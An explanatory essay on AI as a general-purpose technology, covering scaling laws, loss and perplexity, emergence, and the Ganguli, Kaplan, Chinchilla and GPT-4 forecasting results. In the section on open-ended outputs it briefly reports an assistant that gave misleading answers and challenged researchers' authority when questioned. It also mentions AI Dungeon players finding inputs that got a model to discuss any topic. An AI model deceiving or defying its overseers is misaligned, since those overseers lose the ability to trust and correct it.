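# Can AI be a general-purpose technology that surprises its creators? Predictable scaling, capability jumps and forecasting

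## General-purpose technologies, scaling and three kinds of surprise

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are standard examples. Artificial intelligence is now a candidate, especially large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Developers of these models can often calculate beforehand how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they have repeatedly failed to foresee what the larger model could do.

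### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual test in the 1990s. A general-purpose technology should spread to most sectors, improve over time and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make it easier to invent and produce new products or processes. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) uses the American historical record to check how well electricity and information technology meet these criteria.

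Electricity has all three traits, to different degrees. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879, and New York had a large central power station by 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Adoption then spread through every branch of manufacturing and levelled off around 1929. Electricity showed less improvement than information technology, whose price later fell at least 100 times faster. Further invention took time. Textile mills first used electric motors to turn the shafts that steam had turned, and productivity growth picked up only after 1915, as centralized power grids and machines with their own motors spread.

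The third mark is the one that separates a dynamo from a light bulb, in the comparison that Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, draw. Bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, but once every workplace had them the direct gain was over. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electrical energy, freed factories from systems of belts and let owners rearrange the whole floor. Reliable electricity later made new processes possible, such as recovering scrap steel in electric arc furnaces. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI belongs with the dynamo. They also class it with the microscope, as an invention that makes research itself more efficient. (The "GPT" in the names of OpenAI's models is a coincidence: it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

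Jovanovic and Rousseau caution that most technologies have each of the defining characteristics to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in degree. None of these characteristics concerns foresight, so a technology can qualify whether or not it surprises its inventors.

### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. The function takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next.

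Pretraining, the first stage, turns the model's random initial parameters into useful ones. The training program runs a passage through the model and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. It repeats this across a very large corpus. Programmers don't enter any facts about the world during this process. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a trained model learning that apples grow on trees without anyone writing that in. This stage produces a base model.

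The scale of a training run consists of the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare these three quantities to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If developers increase all three together, the model's predictions improve steadily, but if they increase one too little, it limits the gain from the others.

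After pretraining, developers train the model further, most importantly with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions. On a mathematics problem, for instance, the model produces many attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a slightly different account in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). He argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

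How much credit pretraining deserves is partly a matter of emphasis. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives it most of the credit. He holds that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a predictor on a great deal of data.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reads it from left to right and gives the correct tokens the following probabilities (invented for easy arithmetic).

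| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| I really | like | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The loss is the average of the last column: (2.079 + 0.693 + 1.386) / 3 = 1.386. In general, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so here it is e^1.386 ≈ 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No model can achieve this on ordinary text, because people do not write predictably enough. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

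Pachocki treats prediction and compression as one thing because better prediction makes files shorter. With the same numbers, an ideal code uses three bits for the token with probability 1/8, one bit for the token with probability 1/2 and two bits for the token with probability 1/4. That is six bits for three tokens, an average of two bits each, or 1.386 in natural-logarithm units.

Suppose a second model doubles the probability of "really" to 0.25 and changes nothing else. Its loss is 1.155 and its perplexity about 3.2. It would have had the same loss if it had instead doubled the probability of "chocolate" or of "like". We can therefore tell from the average loss that prediction improved, but not which word the model predicted better.

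Loss also depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. If one company's model treats "chocolate" as a single token and another's splits it in two, their average loss per token differs even when the models are equally good. This is one reason Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that scores from different families of models are hard to compare.

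### Loss and performance on tasks

People usually want a model to do tasks such as adding numbers, repairing a program or summarizing a contract, rather than just predict text. Researchers call these downstream tasks. Loss and downstream performance usually improve together. Ganguli and colleagues describe the link as loose and as holding on average across many tasks. Raschka remarks on how well loss still tracks performance in practice. But a single task involves a tiny share of the tokens in a corpus, so a model could go from failing at three-digit addition to doing it competently with little change in its average loss.

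Loss and capability can also diverge because loss describes the base model, while much of what users see comes from later training. Mowshowitz reads figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

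Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the same effect in models whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores rose over time 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. Even if the true figure is 35%, a forecast of loss alone would miss a good part of what makes models more capable.

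### Two meanings of "emergence"

Much of the argument about surprise uses the word "emergence", and the CSET explainer separates two meanings of it.

The older meaning of emergence comes from the study of complex systems. A system shows emergence when it is hard to work out how the whole will behave by looking at its parts, as with an ant colony or a market price. Cars show little emergence, because engineers chose the parts and know how they fit together. People design only a neural network's simple structure and its training procedure, so neural networks show a great deal of it. In this sense, every ability a network acquires is emergent, even ordinary ones.

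In the newer, narrower sense, an emergent ability is one that appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. This sense became common after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper mainly by Google researchers. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET points out that this short definition omits suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both.

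Confusing the two meanings leads to bad inferences. Evidence that abilities grow smoothly would count against the newer meaning but not the older one, since nobody designed those abilities even if they grow smoothly. Something that nobody designed can also be predictable. No engineer sets the billions of parameters that determine a model's loss, yet the loss often follows a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates it to the size of the training run.

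Some complexity scientists reject the newer usage. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, observe that emergence in their field means that a new, simpler description of a system becomes possible, whether or not the change is abrupt. Their example is fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid by bulk properties such as total mass and pressure, without following each molecule. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if the network had also formed simplified internal representations to support it. That requirement is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone could have forecast the ability, which is the question for developers and governments.

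### Three kinds of surprise

"AI surprised its creators" can mean at least three things.

**An ability appears at an unpredicted scale or date.** The best-known case is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the full model to get almost none right.

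As CSET notes, predicting what a model of a given size will do is a scientific problem, while predicting how large a model companies will train next year is an economic one. A forecaster can therefore be right about what a model of a given size will do but wrong about the year in which it will be trained.

**People discover some of a model's abilities only after it has been trained.** Researchers found that asking trained models for step-by-step reasoning could greatly improve their answers to mathematical problems, without any change to the models' parameters. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues were surprised to find that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with very little adaptation.

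Better scaling laws would not remove this kind of surprise, because forecasters cannot predict a score on a test that nobody has thought to write. Testing the finished model helps because it can reveal abilities, but it generally cannot show that the model lacks one.

**The rate of progress changes.** In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and by about 14% a year later.

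The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this suggestion but doubts it. Even a real break in the trend would not show that OpenAI was surprised, because a company knows what it has changed in its own training methods, while outsiders often do not. Such a change can still ruin otherwise sound forecasts. A forecaster might know exactly which level of loss brings which ability but get the date wrong by years because loss reached that level early.

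### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that AI differs in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies because its creators can predict how far a larger training run will lower loss but not which abilities will follow. Most technologies have the three marks of a general-purpose technology to some degree, and none of the marks concerns foresight. They therefore cannot settle the dispute, and the case for a difference in kind has to rest on the surprises.

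There are three competing views. The first, which Ganguli and colleagues put forward in 2022, is that AI is predictable overall but surprising in its specific abilities. The second is that scaling laws are a sound basis for forecasting and, with suitable measurements, can be used to predict much more than loss. The third is that AI is a normal general-purpose technology, and that earlier ones also had unforeseen uses.

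## The view that AI is predictable overall and surprising in its particular abilities

The claim that AI is predictable overall but surprising in its particular abilities comes from a paper that Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released on 15 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. They first called this combination "unusual", then "paradoxical" in the version for a conference that June. They acknowledge that earlier research had already made each point, explicitly or implicitly. Their contribution was to put the points together and ask what would follow if all of them held.

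"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" attributes four features to these models, which produce text, images or other content. Their general performance improves smoothly with scale, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. They also accept inputs on any subject, and their outputs are hard to predict even for a fixed input. According to the paper, the first feature makes the models predictable overall, and the other three make them surprising.

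### Smooth general scaling

This feature combines two links already described, from scale to loss and from loss to downstream tasks. The evidence for the first link is much stronger. On a graph with logarithmic axes, loss plotted against scale follows a straight line across several orders of magnitude, with only tiny deviations. For tasks, Ganguli and colleagues state that improvement on average doesn't imply smooth progress on any one of them.

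An experiment with film ratings shows how a developer could use such trends. It used a public collection of a million ratings, in which about 6,000 people had scored about 4,000 films from 1 to 5. The researchers gave language models of different sizes a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 earlier ratings, and had them predict that person's score for another film. The typical error fell smoothly as the models got larger, from 1.06 points for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average score gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system has an error of 0.82.

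Extending that trend, they calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, over 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the specialised system. They call the result incredible, but it could have helped a company rule out building a recommendation service this way. The extrapolation is very long, and they note that better algorithms could shift the whole trend line.

### Abrupt specific scaling

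For sudden gains the paper plots three examples, all from other groups' published results.

| Models | Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Three-digit addition | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
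| Google's program synthesis models | Writing short Python programs | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The original papers make these jumps look less mysterious, each for a different reason.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the scores behind the addition example. Eight models of increasing size attempted the same 2,000 sums and got 3, 9, 6, 11, 15, 18, 168 and 1,608 right. Memorization explains little of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the sums. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. But OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether the skill appeared suddenly or improved steadily between those sizes.

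The 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% of two-digit sums right, compared with 12% for the next smaller model. Anyone who saw those figures before the largest model was trained had some reason to expect that it would be able to do longer sums.

Other tasks in the same paper behaved differently. OpenAI tested the eight models on five kinds of scrambled word. Scores on three of them rose smoothly with size. Scores on a fourth, in which stray punctuation had to be removed from between the letters, turned sharply upward at the largest model. None of the models could read the fifth kind, reversed words.

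The gap between sizes is even wider for Gopher. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind trained six models, and the second largest had 7.1 billion parameters, about one thirty-ninth of Gopher's 280 billion. Results at those two sizes are as consistent with steady improvement between them as with a sudden jump.

Parameter count is a poor guide to particular abilities. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's later model Chinchilla, though much smaller than Gopher, scored 67.6% on the same exam. On a high-school reading test, Gopher scored 71.6%, while a Microsoft and Nvidia model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 47.9%. In the paper's own account of smooth scaling, parameters are only one of three ingredients, yet its graphs of abrupt scaling plot ability against parameters alone.

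In the programming example, whether performance rises smoothly with model size depends on the score used. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 simple programming problems, each with three tests that a correct program should pass. Each model wrote 80 programs per test problem. Ganguli and colleagues plot the share of programs that passed, which rises unevenly with model size. Austin and colleagues also measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 80 attempts, which rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, to about 60%.

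Scoring the same programs from the same models in two ways therefore gave one fairly predictable curve and one much less predictable one. Both scores are useful, because a developer who can run the tests and discard the failures needs only one success, while someone who will use the first answer needs to know how often the model is right. Researchers later debated whether sudden jumps in general are artefacts of scoring.

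### How a smooth average can contain sudden jumps

Ganguli and colleagues briefly explain that overall performance can be predictable while particular abilities are surprising because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The model has gone from failing at addition to doing it perfectly, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a loss curve.

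This explains how one jump can hide. It doesn't yet explain why the average should follow a smooth law if abilities arrive in jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out one way in which it could. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most often used skills first. Skill number k helps with a share p_k of all predictions, where

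p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

and α is a positive constant, so each skill is rarer than the one before it. If learning a skill lowers the loss on the relevant predictions from b to a, a network with the first n skills has an average loss of about

L_n ≈ a + C × n^−α

where C is another constant. This is a power law, the same form as the scaling laws. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, then n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and loss follows a power law in model size too.

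They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or an even number of 1s. The most common puzzle made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. On each puzzle, the network's loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different puzzles, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

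The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, so someone who knew the frequencies could have forecast roughly when each jump would come. The "tiny slice" argument therefore supports only the claim that abrupt gains are compatible with a smooth average, not that they are unpredictable. Such forecasts are hard to make for ordinary text because nobody has a list of the skills or knows how often each is useful.

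Results from real language models are also messier than those from the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia family of open models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell sharply at one model size. More typically, it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as several skills each helping a little.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the same thing within single training runs. They grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English text that the average loss had hidden. Even a clear breakthrough on a task can be hard to interpret. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that it may reflect one reusable computation or several partial ones that the model acquired together.

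As models grow, their answers can also seem to users to improve in stages while the loss improves smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test in which researchers asked models of the GPT-3 family for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models assigned almost no probability to either correct name. Larger ones mostly answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only still larger ones got both right. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout.

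### The comparison with the weather

Ganguli and colleagues compare particular abilities to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The comparison shows how we can know an average well and its components badly, since single data points vary much more than averages do.

The comparison with weather is misleading in other respects. A season's average is steady because warm and cold days cancel out. In the model that Michaud and colleagues propose, loss falls smoothly because many small gains arrive at different times and nearly all of them reduce the loss. An unusually hot day in March soon passes, but a larger model that has learned to add will usually keep the skill.

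Meteorologists also have long records of daily temperatures, so they know how far a day is likely to stray from the average even when they can't predict which days will. In 2022 nobody had a comparable record of how often AI abilities jump, or by how much. And a seasonal average counts every day equally, whereas loss weights a skill by how often it helps to predict text. A rare skill can therefore have little effect on the loss but matter a great deal to people who use the model or might be harmed by it.

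### Open-ended inputs

Because a language model accepts any text, people discover some of its abilities only after training. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately unpleasant task, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend.

The experimenters used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica had compiled the records to examine COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had found its scores inaccurate and racially biased. The experimenters gave language models 50 examples with known outcomes, followed by a short description of a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

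Accuracy and racial bias both rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. COMPAS was 1.92 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending (a false positive) for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race, although the model made this error less often than COMPAS for both groups.

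The team did not want anyone to use a language model for this, and they warn that the records contain measurement errors and that other definitions of fairness could give different results. The experiment was meant to show that a model trained to predict text could do a harmful task at all, and did it in a biased way, without anyone having intended either, and it shows this well. The result was surprising because nobody had thought to look for this ability. Accuracy increased gradually with model size, and the bias ratio also rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, so this is not an example of a sudden jump.

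The form of an input matters as well as its subject. Austin and colleagues changed only the sample problems they showed their largest model before each test. With one set, the model solved about 60% of tasks, but with many others it solved far fewer. It solved 66.4% of tasks with at least one of the sets. A developer who had tried only one of the weaker sets would have underestimated the model.

### Open-ended outputs

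Even when the input is fixed, a model may give an answer no one expected. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model to tell them something offensive. It replied with a list of offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and challenged their authority.

They regard this as the more familiar kind of unpredictability, because systems with open-ended outputs had existed for decades. They consider the breadth and level of ability new. Some of that ability cannot be measured. They published more than three thousand imitation poems from a large model and found some of them quite impressive, but did not formally evaluate them.

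Their numerical evidence concerns toxic language, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text. They gave models of different sizes 1,000 openings from the internet, half of them toxic, and collected 25 continuations of each, which an automatic detector rated for toxicity. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, after allowing for the toxicity of the opening. Such detectors have biases, and it is unclear how readers would perceive the difference. DeepMind found a similar pattern in its Gopher models when the opening was toxic, but also found that larger models were better at recognising toxic text.

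This result is an odd example of unpredictability. A developer couldn't have predicted which replies would be offensive, but could have forecast from the small models that a larger one would produce more of them. So a harm can increase with scale as smoothly and predictably as a benefit.

### Predictable returns and the race to build

The thesis matters most for investment decisions. Most speculative research requires an open-ended investment for an uncertain return. Scaling laws let a company estimate how much it will cost to reach a given loss before it trains the model. Where a valuable result improves smoothly as loss falls, the company can estimate the return as well. Ganguli and colleagues argue that these estimates make large models much easier to justify inside a big institution.

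Developers can also use the same formulas to divide a budget between model size and data, to check whether a new method still helps at larger scale, and to find mistakes. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, there is probably a problem such as a numerical error or bad data.

Unpredictable abilities, meanwhile, make it hard to foresee what happens after a model is released. The combination of predictable overall performance and unpredictable abilities is worrying because it gives companies good reason to build and release larger models before anyone knows everything the models can do. The paper also cites scientific curiosity and prestige as motives. In a September 2022 policy memo, Ganguli and colleagues predicted that developers would increasingly build and deploy such models "despite their potential for harm".

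Three years after the paper, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the case for investment in similar terms. He wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains", and that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it. If so, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the resources again, so predictable gains can still become very expensive.

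An obvious objection is that customers pay for particular abilities, such as writing working code, and on this view developers can't predict those. A falling loss has no value in itself. Ganguli and colleagues answer that a general model has many uses, so a company need not know which search queries will improve or which applications will succeed if it can count on gains across the whole range. That answer is reasonable for a firm that sells one model to everyone, but much weaker for a firm that needs one specific ability by a certain date.

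The evidence for the incentive is suggestive. About a year after GPT-3, developers announced a series of models of similar size or larger in quick succession, and by early 2022 there were at least nine from companies in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel. Over roughly a decade, the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, while universities' share of such work had fallen sharply. This fits the argument, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 impressed people and rivals copied it. The timeline alone doesn't show whether companies were motivated by confidence in scaling laws or by a desire for prestige.

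### Limits of the 2022 evidence

The three graphs, which Ganguli and colleagues chose to illustrate the point, show that steep rises happen but not how often. Their only evidence on frequency is their experience that jumps affect a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare". They call for a systematic study of how common jumps are, which tasks they affect, and whether any early indicator predicts them. If a reliable indicator exists, many of these abilities just haven't been predicted yet, and the claim that they "can't be predicted" is too strong.

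None of the three examples includes a forecast recorded beforehand. The argument relies on readers covering the right-hand side of the graph, imagining that the flat part continues, and feeling surprised. Real forecasters might have used other information, such as the two-digit sums.

*Scaling Language Models* reports a recorded forecast for MMLU. On average, 73 forecasters had expected the best score of any system to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher's score of 60.0%, published in December 2021, came about a year earlier than they had expected. Extending the trend from the smaller Gopher models would have produced a far larger error. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure in March 2022, 15 months early, which suggests that the forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress more than the chance of a jump.

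Later cases of unforeseen abilities are relevant to whether the thesis held up, but they don't strengthen the evidence originally given for it. The 2022 paper also didn't try to settle whether AI differs in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies. Anthropic's memo contrasts large models with older AI systems that each did a single task. It doesn't discuss electricity or steam, so anyone extending the claim to them would have to supply the comparison.

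## The view that scaling laws are a sound basis for forecasting

People who trust scaling laws accept most of what Ganguli and colleagues reported, but they emphasize how predictable loss is. A developer can train a set of cheap models, fit a formula to their losses and calculate the loss of a model thousands of times more expensive. Since 2023, developers have published several such forecasts that were very close to the actual results. If lower loss must also make models more capable in the long run, these forecasts are also evidence about future capabilities.

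The laws have already guided very large investments. Before the 2020s, most AI researchers sought progress through new neural network designs, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, have credited the discovery of scaling laws with the shift to ever larger models.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on model size, data and compute. (Jared Kaplan, the lead author, is now at Anthropic.) The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training sets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

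Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For model size the formula was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Under a power law, doubling N always multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 2^−0.076 or about 0.95. It makes no difference whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The formulas for data and compute have the same form with different exponents, and the last two columns below follow from the exponents.

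| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls 5% | About 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | Loss falls 6% | About 1,500 times |
| Compute, well allocated | 0.050 | Loss falls 3% | About 1 million times |

These are steeply diminishing returns, but people were impressed by how regular they were. The trend for compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and little else about the models seemed to matter. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. When they tested the models on books or Wikipedia instead of web pages, the loss was higher, but by a roughly constant amount as the models improved. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the overall properties of a gas without describing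 its individual molecules.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why their scaling laws hold, and wrote that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. The laws also contradict each other if extended far enough. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and only a little on more data. If developers kept following that advice, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and said the laws must break down there or earlier.

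### The correction of 2022

The advice on data proved wrong well before that point. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that developers should increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's team would multiply each by about 3.2.

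"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes much of its disagreement with the 2020 results from Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run so that the model settles. Kaplan's team used one fixed schedule for nearly all their runs. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. Short runs therefore seemed less effective than they were, which distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data. The 2020 models were also smaller, many of them below 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

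The mistake was expensive. GPT-3, Gopher and two other large models of the period had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to the new analysis, they were much too big for that amount of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a single formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, per token, in natural-logarithm units.
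- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal predictor.
- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data. B and β play the same roles here as A and α.

The team estimated the five constants from its training runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, since each token requires roughly six operations per parameter.

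### A worked example

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data penalty is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. The table extends the calculation to ten and a hundred times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data.

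| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 and the next by 0.05. Each step costs a developer ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by less, but the developer can calculate the reduction before spending anything. The formula has no terms for abilities such as arithmetic, programming or persuasion, so we can't tell from a loss of 1.86 alone what a model can do.

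The formula also shows why Gopher used its compute inefficiently. Its 280 billion parameters give a size penalty of only 0.052, but its 300 billion training tokens give a data penalty of 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used almost the same compute and has a predicted loss of 1.94.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla to check this reasoning, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection. This tested which model would do better, and there were only two large runs to compare. On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. The formula correctly implied that Chinchilla would predict text better overall, but nobody could have used it to identify the subjects where Chinchilla would do worse.

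The published constants should be used with some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of DeepMind's runs from the coloured dots in a graph and fitted the same formula again. They estimated E at 1.82 and the data exponent at 0.37. DeepMind's team had rounded its data exponent too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which members of the team later confirmed. The early stop also made the error margins far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

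The original and refitted constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97 respectively, but their predictions diverge at larger scales. At a hundred times the compute, the original constants predict 1.81 and the refitted ones 1.89. Under the refitted constants, 1.81 is about the lowest loss any model could ever reach. So a formula can fit the available runs tolerably well and still forecast poorly far beyond them. The refit did strengthen the case for the main recommendation. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and that its two other methods supported, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

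### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the first public test of such a forecast on a leading model. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, c is the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b are fitted constants (b is negative, so that loss falls as compute rises). The company made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at any partial results. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

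OpenAI then tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill. It chose HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions and a computer tests them. The company extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that work) from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

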